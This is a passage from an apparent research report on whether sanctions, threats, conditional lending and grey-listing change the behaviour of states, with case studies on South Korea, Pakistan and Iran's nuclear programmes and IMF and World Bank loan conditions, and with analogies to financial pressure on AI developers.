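| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference is statistically significant overall, though for trade alone it narrowly misses the 10% level. The targets in the right-hand column had already turned down a threat, so the difference does not mean that threats are a stronger tool than sanctions. It is fairer to take the two columns together. American pressure brought significant concessions in 115 of the 195 disputes, or 59%, whereas counting only the imposed sanctions would have given 42%. The threats also depended on the sanctions. In many of the environmental disputes, the target gave in within days of the sanctions starting,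 once it realised that the United States was not bluffing.

Pape had already argued that trade disputes reveal little about whether sanctions can achieve ambitious political goals. Drezner replies that at least six statistical studies found no significant benefit from adding military force, so the absence of force from trade disputes should not matter much. He adds that higher stakes would make targets resist both threats and sanctions more, and so would not remove the gap between them. That is reasonable, but higher stakes would also leave fewer successes for the selection effect to hide. If only 10 of the 100 governments in the example would ever give in, it could hide at most 10.

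Drezner also notes that there could be a bias in the other direction, because governments may keep quiet when they expect a refusal, which would make threats look more effective than they are. The broader data of Morgan and colleagues suggest a smaller advantage for threats. Of their 576 successes, including settlements, 262 came before any sanctions were imposed and 314 came after. Dividing these by the 567 cases with only a threat and the 845 with sanctions gives success rates of about 46% and 37%. The gap is nine percentage points, compared with Drezner's 25, but this calculation counts unknown outcomes as failures, so the true gap could be different.

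Even these data mostly measure compellence and leave out most deterrence. American law threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorists or tests a nuclear weapon, but Morgan and colleagues include a country only if it breaks such a law. This is reasonable, because otherwise they would credit the United States with restraining every country that never wanted a bomb. But the AI Act and SB 53 are also standing threats, and a dataset built this way would omit any developer that complied with them.

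*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* argues that sanctions on one country can lead others to change their behaviour before anyone threatens them. This kind of deterrence is usually hard to test, because success means that nothing happens. The paper examines trade in goods with both civilian and military uses, where a country's caution may show up in what it sells.

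### What makes a target more likely to give in

Sanctions succeed more often when they demand less. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, modest demands such as the release of a political prisoner succeeded 51% of the time, and all other demands 30%. Attempts to stop minor military adventures did worst, at 21%. The difficulty of the demand still mattered when the team controlled for other factors. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that targets are more likely to meet narrow demands than vague ones. Libya, for instance, could hand over the suspects in an airliner bombing without giving up much else, whereas a government told to improve human rights has no obvious point at which it has done enough.

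The cost to the target also predicts success fairly consistently. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average and failed ones 1.6%, excluding Iraq in the 1990s, whose losses were extreme. PoliSciData's *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* summarises a study that used the data on threats and tried many statistical models. Severe costs and the involvement of an international institution predicted the success of both threats and imposed sanctions, while the results for other factors depended more on the choice of model.

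Friendly countries give in to sanctions more often than hostile ones. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 46% of episodes where prior relations were cordial, 33% where they were neutral and 19% where they were hostile. Friendly countries usually have more trade and aid to lose, and they have less reason to fear that conceding will lead to more demands. The team's statistical analysis modestly supports this pattern.

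The evidence on trade dependence is weaker. The sanctioning side accounted for 33% of the target's foreign trade in successful episodes and 29% in failures, and the difference rarely mattered once the team controlled for other factors. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find a clearer pattern when they measure trade between the two sides as a share of the target's gross domestic product. Nearly half of sanctions succeed when that share exceeds 10%. Their measure is probably better, because a country that trades very little can lose almost nothing even if all its trade is with the sanctioning side. But they do not control for other differences between the countries.

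Researchers disagree about whether sanctions work better when allies join them. Hufbauer and colleagues find no overall difference in international cooperation between successful and failed sanctions, though successful ones had more cooperation when the demands were large. Morgan and colleagues find that sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time and sanctions by one country 31%. The disagreement may arise partly because governments look for partners mainly when the task is hard, which makes partners look less useful than they are. Partners can also make sanctions less effective if winning their agreement takes months or weakens the measures.

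Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4, but this gap may partly reflect how sanctions end. They usually end when the target gives in, so successes would tend to be shorter even if speed had no effect. There are still good reasons to act quickly. A target that has time can find new suppliers or a powerful ally, and episodes in which a rival power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average. In 1988 the Reagan administration gradually imposed sanctions on Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, then weakened them with exemptions to spare the economy. The sanctions failed, and the United States used military force.

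The type of sanction makes some difference too. Financial sanctions alone succeeded 36% of the time, trade controls alone 25%, and a combination of financial, export and import sanctions 40%. Most of the financial sanctions were cuts in government aid, and interruptions of private loans and investment were much rarer, so these figures don't show that lenders and investors have the most influence.

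None of these factors predicts very much. In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott warns that the 204 episodes vary widely and that the models omit a lot. The models' pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit with a maximum of 1, stayed below 0.25.

### How targets hold out

Pape gives three reasons why governments resist sanctions. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interests, even under a weak government. Officials can reduce the damage by finding other goods, suppliers or customers. Unpopular rulers can shift the remaining losses onto their opponents or people without political power.

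*Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026) compares 20 past and continuing American campaigns of economic pressure, including old embargoes, modern financial sanctions, restrictions on technology and tariffs used as threats. Kilcrease chose the cases to represent the main types of campaign, so they can be used to compare how campaigns work but not to estimate how often they succeed. She concludes that policymakers should expect every target to adapt, and that an adversary able to supply the target matters as much as an ally that joins the sanctions.

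Kilcrease also argues that the United States has weakened its own threats by using them so often. Other countries have responded by building systems that do not depend on the United States, and they may respond to controls on AI chips in the same way. She recommends that officials decide before a campaign begins what would count as failure. Hufbauer and colleagues describe a problem this would address, that governments leave failed sanctions in place for years because they hate to admit defeat.

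### The costs to everyone else

Sanctions on a whole economy hurt people who had no part in the decision that prompted them. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, targeted governments very often respond by treating their own citizens more harshly. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how authoritarian rulers can shift the losses onto their opponents and give the remaining business to their supporters, as happened in Iraq in the 1990s. The sanctions may then strengthen those rulers.

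Narrower sanctions are meant to avoid harming the population, but they may not succeed. PoliSciData's *How Targeted Sanctions Can Make Human Rights Worse* describes a study of sanctions against parts of the leadership in African countries between 1992 and 2008, and suggests that sanctions on leaders can also make matters worse for the population.

The sanctioning country also loses business. Drezner cites an estimate from the 1990s that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports. Such losses make sanctions less credible, because a target that sees the other side's exporters lobbying for an exemption has reason to wait. Hufbauer and colleagues give the example of American sanctions on investment in Iranian oil and gas. The United States waived them for European companies, so Iran kept its access to Western money and drilling technology.

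A government that suspends an AI model also hurts the developer's customers and the businesses that have built products on the model. Most of them can switch to another model, so they would probably suffer much less than the population of a country under embargo. Their complaints may still make the government reluctant to threaten a suspension again.

### From countries to companies

The selection effect should apply just as strongly to companies, because it requires only that both sides lose when a threat is carried out and that targets expect those losses. A list of the developers a regulator has fined would therefore be weak evidence of how well the fines deter. If a regulator has never fined anyone, the threat of fines may have made every developer comply, or it may have had no effect.

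The advantage of modest demands probably also applies to AI developers, because a demand that is easier to meet lowers D in the compliance condition. Drezner's disputes are the closest parallel. Asking a developer to add a filter is more like asking a country to change its fishing rules than asking a dictator to resign. Asking a company to stop building advanced models is closer to asking a dictator to resign, since its managers would be giving up the business.

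A company can lose a much larger share of its income than a sanctioned country does. Successful sanctions cost the target country an average of 3.3% of its income, while an order suspending all of a developer's products would cut off most of its revenue while it lasted. A company may also be less able than a country to survive its losses, because it can run out of money and close. Its investors can also remove its managers or sell their shares.

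Findings about nationalism and dictatorship don't apply directly to a company, because its staff and customers can leave. They matter again if a foreign government applies the pressure. The developer's home government may regard the company as a national asset and help it, which would make the dispute one between states. A company facing only its own government has no such protector, and may have to move abroad or find foreign customers to escape the pressure.

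Pape's objection about force also applies differently to companies. A government can get a court order against a company on its own territory and send officials to enforce it. That makes compliance more likely than it is between states, but makes it hard to tell whether the company gave in because of the money or because it had to obey the law.

A greater difficulty is that sanctions may work too slowly for AI. About half of the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data ended within a year, and three quarters within 2.7 years. That is quick for diplomacy, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. If a sanction took a year to work, the developer might withdraw a model that few people still used.

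## Did the threat of lost finance stop countries from seeking nuclear weapons?

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to financial pressure on AI developers, because they aimed to keep a dangerous technology from being built at all. The United States lent foreign governments money to buy American power reactors and gave many of them economic and military aid, and it could withhold both the loans and the aid.

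### South Korea's reprocessing plant

A nuclear reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the spent fuel so that it can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme, and his government negotiated to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) links the programme to the Nixon administration's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. South Korean officials said the plant was for research, but an American official pointed out that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

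South Korea also wanted a second American power reactor, Kori-2. The US government's Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, was to provide a loan of $132 million and another $117 million in credits and guarantees. In June 1975 the chairman of the responsible House subcommittee told the bank that financing would be "most inadvisable" unless South Korea promised not to acquire its own reprocessing plant. His letter is attached to *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo by three State Department officials, Habib, Vest and Lord, who thought South Korea would probably give in.

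They had good reason to think so. The French company wanted only about $4 million for its expenses if South Korea cancelled, less than 2% of the $249 million at stake. But in a separate memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, National Security Council staff members Lodal and Elliott were pessimistic about the longer term. They thought South Korea might postpone the plant to protect its reactors, but that its reasons for wanting a bomb would remain and it could later try another supplier or build a plant itself.

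The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the purchase that summer. On 8 September the acting foreign minister refused, and Sneider told him that the refusal put the Kori-2 loan at risk. The government refused again on 23 October. Its officials resented the request because Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and the United States had not objected.

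In November, Habib and Lord (1975) wrote in *Korean Reprocessing* that South Korean leaders had refused partly because they seemed to think the United States would eventually back down and lend the money, and that other countries would sell them reactors if it did not. French companies were already discussing such sales. Habib and Lord recommended warning South Korea explicitly that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the Kori-2 credits. On 2 December, the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, approved a tougher approach.

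A week later Habib, a former ambassador to Seoul, met Park in secret. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi, 2014) suggests that Habib may have threatened sanctions, but the record of the conversation was still classified. By 14 January South Korea's deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position, according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*. The government then postponed the purchase indefinitely. On 26 January it signed a contract for a Canadian reactor, which American officials had said it could have if it gave up the plant (The Korea Times, 2008, citing released Korean documents).

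Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister agreed that month that they had struck a "knockout blow", but South Korea had still not cancelled the French contract. In May the secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that the United States would review its support for South Korea unless Park gave up the plant. In August North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone, and American and South Korean forces responded with a joint show of strength. South Korea had cancelled the contract by mid-September.

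### The loan and the alliance

The order of events suggests that the threat to the loan was not enough on its own. South Korea refused again six weeks after Sneider had linked the plant to the Kori-2 money, and it wavered only after Habib's visit. Its prime minister later explained that Park had recognised the risk to relations with the United States. The final cancellation followed Rumsfeld's warning and a military operation that, in Choi's view, helped restore Park's confidence in American protection.

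Other accounts also emphasise the alliance. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes an American threat to break it. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* compares American efforts to do so and finds that the target country's overall relationship with the United States has usually mattered most. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, stopping South Korea required strong political pressure and the cooperation of the Canadian and French governments.

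The security threat did not work on its own either. The previous secretary of defence told Park in August 1975 that breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would end the alliance, but two weeks later South Korea refused to cancel the plant. The two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. In their plan, Habib and Lord ruled out threats to the security relationship, yet they told diplomats to stress that the relationship depended on cancellation. The reactor finance was probably a substantial reason for South Korea to comply, and the alliance the decisive one.

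Park could not have built a weapon soon, and Choi argues that Park used the programme as a bargaining chip to keep American troops in South Korea. If so, starting the programme gave him leverage. A funder who pays developers to abandon dangerous projects could likewise encourage them to start projects that they can be paid to abandon.

### Pakistan and the waivers

France had also agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but it pulled out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was learning to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had copied while working in the Dutch enrichment industry. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan, as American law required for countries that imported enrichment equipment without full international safeguards.

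Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the law for six years, and the Reagan administration promised Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. The 1985 Pressler Amendment allowed further aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year until 1989, although their officials knew the weapons programme was continuing.

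Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President Bush declined to make the statement, and the United States stopped its aid and held back fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for. Pakistan kept its programme. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and other benefits if it did not test its own, but Pakistan did so later that month.

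American law then required broad sanctions on both countries, including an end to most aid and government credit. Congress began loosening them within two months by exempting credits for farm exports, so that American growers could compete for a Pakistani wheat order. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, days after the 11 September attacks, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

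The nuclear laws blocked American aid to Pakistan for less than three of the eleven and a half years between the first cut-off and the second. Pakistani leaders could reasonably conclude that the penalty depended on how much the United States needed them. This lowers p, the chance of punishment in the compliance condition. Even perfect detection would not have raised p much, because the United States already knew what Pakistan was doing and chose not to act.

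The Pressler Amendment also set its threshold too late. Pakistan could prepare almost everything it needed for a bomb without losing aid, as long as the US president could certify that it did not possess one. By the time the aid stopped, Pakistan would have had to give up a nearly finished weapon, and it is harder to persuade a country to do that than to persuade it not to start. A regulator that acts only when an AI model is ready for release would have the same problem. A government that relies on a developer's models for its own defence would be tempted to grant waivers too.

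### Miller's evidence on deterrence

Countries that never started a nuclear programme attract less attention than Pakistan, which defied the United States. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) examined whether the threat of sanctions had deterred these countries. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and compiled a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

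Miller starts from the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the United States began to impose them regularly. A leader who takes the threat seriously will consider it before starting a programme. Countries that rely heavily on the United States for trade and security have the most to lose, so they should be the ones that hold back. Because of this selection effect, those that go ahead should mostly be isolated countries that sanctions can hardly hurt.

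The evidence fits this account. Since the late 1970s, countries dependent on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons, while sanctions imposed on existing programmes have mostly failed to stop them. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen new programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple afterwards. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes most of this decline to the threat of sanctions.

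South Korea and Taiwan are partial exceptions, because both depended on the United States but still started programmes, which they later stopped. According to the thesis, a credible threat can still halt a dependent country's programme if the country had underestimated the risk of sanctions. That matches Habib and Lord's impression that South Korean leaders thought the Americans were bluffing.

Miller's later book largely persuaded the specialists who discussed it in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security. One of them, Julia MacDonald, found his emphasis on sanctions convincing. But there are several reasons to be cautious about applying the result to finance.

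Miller's measure of vulnerability combines economic and military dependence, so a country would count as deterred whether it feared losing American loans or American troops. The South Korean case suggests that the troops may matter more. AI developers don't rely on lenders or regulators for military protection, so a financial threat to a developer would lack the military pressure that probably influenced Park.

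New nuclear weapons programmes may also have become rarer after the late 1970s because the technology became harder to buy. From 1975, the main exporting countries began to agree on restrictions on sensitive sales. The data would show no weapons programme for a government that could not find a seller, just as for one that feared sanctions, but only the latter is a case of deterrence. Dependent countries may also have less need of a bomb because the United States protects many of them, but this less easily explains the decline, since it protected them before the late 1970s too.

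The numbers are also small. There were about a dozen new programmes in one period and two or so in the next, so a few decisions made for unrelated reasons could change the result noticeably. Miller's finding is good evidence that dependence on the United States discouraged countries from seeking the bomb, but weaker evidence that the threat of losing money would have done so alone.

### Iran and unreliable relief

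Imposed sanctions did contribute to a large concession by Iran. After years of pressure on its oil sales and banks, Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its enrichment of uranium, reduce its stockpile and admit more inspectors. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. The United States kept sanctions imposed for other reasons, and many large European banks still avoided business with Iran because they feared American penalties.

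In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He restored all the American sanctions by November. The European governments still supported the agreement, but companies such as the French oil firm Total left Iran to protect their access to American finance. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in mid-2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. The agreement's limit was 3.67%, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to roughly 90%.

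Supporters of the withdrawal objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. They expected harsher sanctions to produce a better deal, but Trump's first term ended without one.

Sanctions are weaker when relief is unreliable. Suppose sanctions cost a country $15 billion and giving up its programme would cost it $10 billion. If relief is certain, the country gains $5 billion by complying. If there is an even chance that the sanctions will return, complying saves it only $7.5 billion on average, which is less than the $10 billion cost, so it does better to refuse. In the compliance condition, less reliable relief means a higher e, the chance of being punished despite complying. Doubling the sanctions would not necessarily make a country more willing to negotiate if the fear of their return also doubled.

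The problem can arise between allies too. Park had given up his nuclear programme partly in return for American protection, but he tried to revive it after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election promising to withdraw American troops from South Korea.

Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, with government export credits and clear legal guidance on which business is allowed once sanctions end. That would address the European banks' reluctance. He also suggests putting nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes, which sometimes means lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. Neither step would bind a later president. A contributor to the ISSF roundtable saw Trump's decision as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by the other political party. Relief is safer in a contract that courts will enforce, and a lender can offer a company such a contract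 more easily than one government can offer it to another.

### How far the comparison goes

American officials had a long time to pressure South Korea. They learned of its plans in late 1974, when they estimated that it could have a weapon by 1980. Sneider first asked it to cancel the plant in the summer of 1975, and it took about a year to do so. Both refusals came early enough for American officials to try stronger measures. By contrast, a developer can release a finished AI model in a day, and outsiders may not know that it exists until then.

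There were also few parties to persuade, since one government wanted the plant and one company was selling it. The French were willing to give up the sale because, as one of their officials told the Americans, there was little money in reprocessing. Investors and chip makers earn far more from AI developers. Several companies may also be close to matching a given model, so stopping one developer would achieve less than stopping South Korea's only supplier.

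A reprocessing plant is large and recognisable, so American officials could object to one without proving what South Korea would do with it. Even so, one State Department bureau doubted how far the United States could press a treaty member to abandon a small plant when the evidence of its intentions was ambiguous. The danger of an AI model is harder to see, since two models can look alike from outside but differ greatly in what they will help a user do. Finding the difference requires testing, and usually only the developer can test a model before release.

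Habib and Lord also considered letting South Korea have the plant under strict conditions, including American access and limits on how much plutonium it could keep. They rejected this partly because South Korea could drop the conditions later and keep the plant. Similarly, anyone who downloads an open-weight model released with safeguards could remove them and keep the model.

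## Does making loans and access to finance conditional change behaviour?

American officials used an export loan as a bargaining tool by threatening to withhold it from South Korea's reactor project. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank routinely attach conditions to their loans. The IMF lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills, and the World Bank lends for development. In 1980 the World Bank began making "structural adjustment" loans, which pay governments to change their economic policies rather than to build roads or dams. There have been hundreds of such loans, so they provide much more evidence than the few nuclear disputes.

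### How a conditional loan works

A government that wants an IMF loan first agrees with the Fund's staff on a programme of policies, often lasting three or four years. The Executive Board, which represents the member countries, then approves the loan, and the government receives it in instalments. Before each later instalment, the staff review the government's progress and the Board decides whether to pay.

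| Condition | Example | What happens if the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Raise electricity prices to cover costs before the Board meets | The Board does not normally approve the loan or instalment |
| Performance criterion | Keep the budget deficit below a ceiling | The government needs a waiver to get the next instalment |
| Indicative target | Collect a certain amount of tax | The Board considers it, but the government needs no waiver |
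| Structural benchmark | Change the law on state-owned companies | The same |

A waiver lets the government draw the money even though it has missed a performance criterion. According to the IMF, the Board may grant one if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for example because the deviation was minor or the government is correcting it. Structural reforms could also be performance criteria until the Fund abolished that category, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018). A government that fails to pass a promised law therefore no longer needs a waiver.

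The IMF's guidelines allow loan conditions to require either an action, such as raising a tax, or a result, such as collecting more revenue. Actions are easier to check and for a government to control, but they may not produce the result the lender wants.

Sri Lanka's current IMF programme began in March 2023 and is worth about $3 billion. One of its benchmarks was to keep fuel and electricity prices high enough to cover costs. According to Hiru News, Sri Lanka had missed the benchmark for electricity since January 2026 and for fuel since April. The IMF made restoring these prices a prior action, and Sri Lanka restored them. Missing a benchmark had no automatic consequence, but Sri Lanka couldn't get the next instalment without completing the prior action, which is probably why it acted.

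Sri Lanka also broke two performance criteria by falling behind on foreign payments and tightening its import restrictions. The IMF's Board still released about $695 million in May, as Lanka Business Online's *IMF Board Approves Sri Lanka’s Fifth & Sixth Reviews* (2026) reports. That brought the total paid to more than three quarters of the loan. Each payment leaves the lender with less to withhold, so it has the most influence over reforms it demands early.

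### What predicts whether reforms succeed

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes*, studied World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995. They used the judgements of the Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its senior management. The evaluators assessed whether reforms such as freer trade had happened, not just whether the government had met the loan's conditions. Of the 182 loans with nearly complete data, 65 (36%) had failed.

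| Average for each group | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Share with an elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Successful and failed programmes had almost the same number of conditions but differed in their politics. In Dollar and Svensson's model, a recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic divisions made failure more likely. The political factors alone correctly predicted 75% of outcomes, although predicting success every time would have been right for about 64%.

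Failed loans received nearly 50% more supervision than successful ones, possibly because World Bank staff spent more time on loans that were already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used factors such as a country's region and population, which affected how much staff time the Bank spent on a loan but, they argued, did not directly affect whether it succeeded. With this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect on success.

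The corrected estimates are imprecise, however. The margin of error for preparation includes an effect about three times as large as the one in the uncorrected data. Dollar and Svensson also excluded the number of conditions from the outcome model before making the correction, because it showed no relationship with success. But if the Bank imposed more conditions on governments it trusted less, those conditions could have helped even though the data showed no relationship. The study gives good reason to doubt that adding conditions makes a bad loan succeed, but it does not prove that conditions are useless.

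Research on the IMF has reached a similar conclusion. In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues (2003) studied 170 programmes and found that implementation depended mainly on domestic politics. Powerful special interests and political instability made it worse, while the extent and structure of the conditions made no material difference.

### Why domestic support matters more than extra conditions

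A reluctant government can meet a condition without carrying out the reform behind it. For example, it can cut a tariff and then require a licence for the same imports, or privatise a company by selling it to the president's friends. The lender could write a further condition to close each loophole, but it is unlikely to foresee them all. A government that wants the reform has no reason to look for loopholes, and it will defend the reform after the final instalment, when the lender has nothing left to withhold.

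Dollar and Svensson concluded that lenders should look for reformers instead of trying to create them. Conditions may still help a willing government by binding it to reforms it already wants. Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, describes how Uruguay's government sought an IMF agreement in 1990 although it had little need for the money. It wanted the conditions because they gave opponents more to lose by rejecting its budget cuts.

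Dollar and Svensson measured elections, government crises and years in power, which may be related to support for reform, but they did not measure that support directly. They also compared only countries that received loans, so they could not tell whether the loans made reform more likely. They cite the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who argued that aid in major post-war cases had helped committed reformers keep political support by increasing the benefits of reform. Aid can therefore help reform even if adding more conditions does not.

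Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013) give more weight to the lender in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*. They analysed more than 6,000 World Bank projects and found that about 80% of the variation in performance was between projects in the same country. Performance also depended on the manager the Bank put in charge. However, most of these projects were investments such as roads and schools. Good staff can help a government build a road it wants, but it's much harder for them to persuade a reluctant government to close a state company.

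Repeated loans have a worse record. Easterly's *What did structural adjustment adjust* (2005) looked at the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999. None achieved reasonable growth while keeping all policy distortions, such as high inflation, under control. Countries in trouble are more likely to keep borrowing, so the loans did not necessarily cause these results. When Easterly used a statistical method intended to correct for this, he still found no positive effect on policies or growth.

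### The IMF's latest review

In September 2026 the IMF's Executive Board concluded a review of the conditions in 132 programmes it had approved between 2018 and 2024. Governments had met more than 80% of the structural conditions, some of them late, according to Geo News' *Making stabilisation last* (2026). But reforms planned as a series of steps grew deeper at each step only 27% of the time. Conditions on trade and state-owned companies often received little follow-up.

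The two figures are compatible because a government can meet each condition by doing something small. A ministry might publish a plan for reforming the electricity company one year and appoint a committee to study it the next. A lender that counted only completed conditions would count both years as successes. Dollar and Svensson avoided this problem by using judgements of the whole reform, which may be one reason they found a lower success rate.

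The review also examined 13 programmes in which governments had repeatedly missed binding targets, including one that Pakistan began in 2013. The governments' corrective measures were generally appropriate, but some were only temporary, such as collecting old tax debts. In election years, when domestic pressure to spend is strongest, governments with loans from the Fund's main account typically fell short of their forecast budget balance by about half a percent of national income.

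The review found that strong early budget cuts were associated with better results later. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) objects that such cuts make ordinary people bear the burden of the adjustment. Both may be right, because a programme can improve a government's finances and still cause hardship. That hardship may also weaken compliance, because a programme that makes most voters poorer gives the opposition a reason to promise to reverse it.

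### Why lenders pay anyway

Conditions can deter a government from breaking its promises only if the lender is willing to withhold the money. Dollar and Svensson report Svensson's earlier finding that lenders paid out almost all adjustment loans in full, even when governments had not met the conditions.

Svensson (2003) explained why conditional aid fails to bring about reform in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?*. An aid agency usually sets aside a fixed sum for each country. If the country fails to reform, the agency's officials must either pay anyway or explain why they have not spent their budget, and they may get a smaller one next year. They may also care about the poor people whom a refusal would hurt. The government knows this, so it has less reason to reform. By the time evaluators judge the programme a failure, the officials have often moved to other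 jobs.

Svensson proposes setting aside one sum for a group of countries and dividing it according to their performance. Suppose an agency has $200 million for two countries. If it reserves $100 million for each, it must leave $100 million unspent if it refuses one. If it doesn't fix the shares in advance, it can give $150 million to the better reformer and $50 million to the other, and still spend everything. A funder that supported several AI developers could do the same. The method works less well if one recipient has bad luck, because the agency may mistake this for lack of effort.

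Powerful friends can also protect a borrower from enforcement. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone, 2004) examined how strictly the IMF enforced the conditions of its African programmes in the 1990s. Countries had shorter loan suspensions if they received a lot of American aid, belonged to post-colonial institutions or voted like France at the United Nations. Stone's earlier book on former communist countries, *Lending Credibility*, found a similar pattern for those that received more American aid. He concludes that the threat to stop lending was not credible because the governments that control the IMF intervened on behalf of their friends.

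More recent research suggests that this favouritism starts before any breach. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans, and that their conditions are less strict.

The IMF has long known that its rules on waivers are too loose. In 2002 IMF staff wrote that some of its guidance, including that on waivers, had "lost much of its force". A later IMF review found that waivers for structural criteria had not become rarer, but that governments had become better at carrying out the reforms after receiving a waiver. In those cases the waiver delayed the reform but did not end it.

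Waivers and extensions are still common. In 2026 Egypt asked for a waiver and more time after its sales of state companies had stalled, according to the IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026). The IMF's Board extended the programme and released about $2.3 billion, according to Zawya's *IMF completes 5th, 6th reviews of Egypt program; unlocks $2.3bln in funding*. The Gambia missed two of its seven performance criteria by a large margin, mainly because it had overspent. IMF staff still agreed to increase its loan by about $17 million, provided that the country first took certain agreed steps and the Board approved, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026).

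This leniency may be justified. A war in the Middle East had raised fuel prices, and Sri Lanka had suffered a cyclone. Stopping a loan because of a cyclone would punish a government for something it could not control, which would raise e in the compliance condition and weaken the government's incentive to comply. Forgiving a government for overspending lowers p instead. A good waiver rule would distinguish these cases by the cause of the breach and treat friendly and unfriendly countries alike.

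### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations on how countries should prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no money to lend or withhold, but it can put countries on a "grey list" for increased monitoring. Experts from other countries and international bodies check whether each country follows the recommendations. If they find serious weaknesses, the country normally has a year to make progress before the FATF decides whether to list it.

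A grey-listed country agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF reviews its progress up to three times a year and removes it from the list only after inspectors visit and confirm that the reforms are in place. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on a separate blacklist, and the FATF asks other countries to require stricter checks or take stronger measures for them. It does not ask for automatic extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries.

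Many banks make extra checks anyway, because handling criminal money can lead to very large penalties. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle an American case over failures that had let Mexican drug gangs launder money. Banks take a listing as a sign that payments from the country are riskier, and may respond by asking for more documents, charging more or closing accounts. Governments don't have to order or pay for these measures, which is why some proposals for AI oversight copy the design.

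Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, compared how soon countries listed by the FATF and unlisted countries made financing terrorism a crime. She found that listing made a country significantly more likely to do so, and that banks moved resources away from listed countries. Her explanation requires investors to trust the FATF's judgement and the country to need foreign capital.

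Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. Foreign direct investment, such as buying or building a factory, fell by 3.0% of national income, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9%. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and machine learning to select the other factors to control for.

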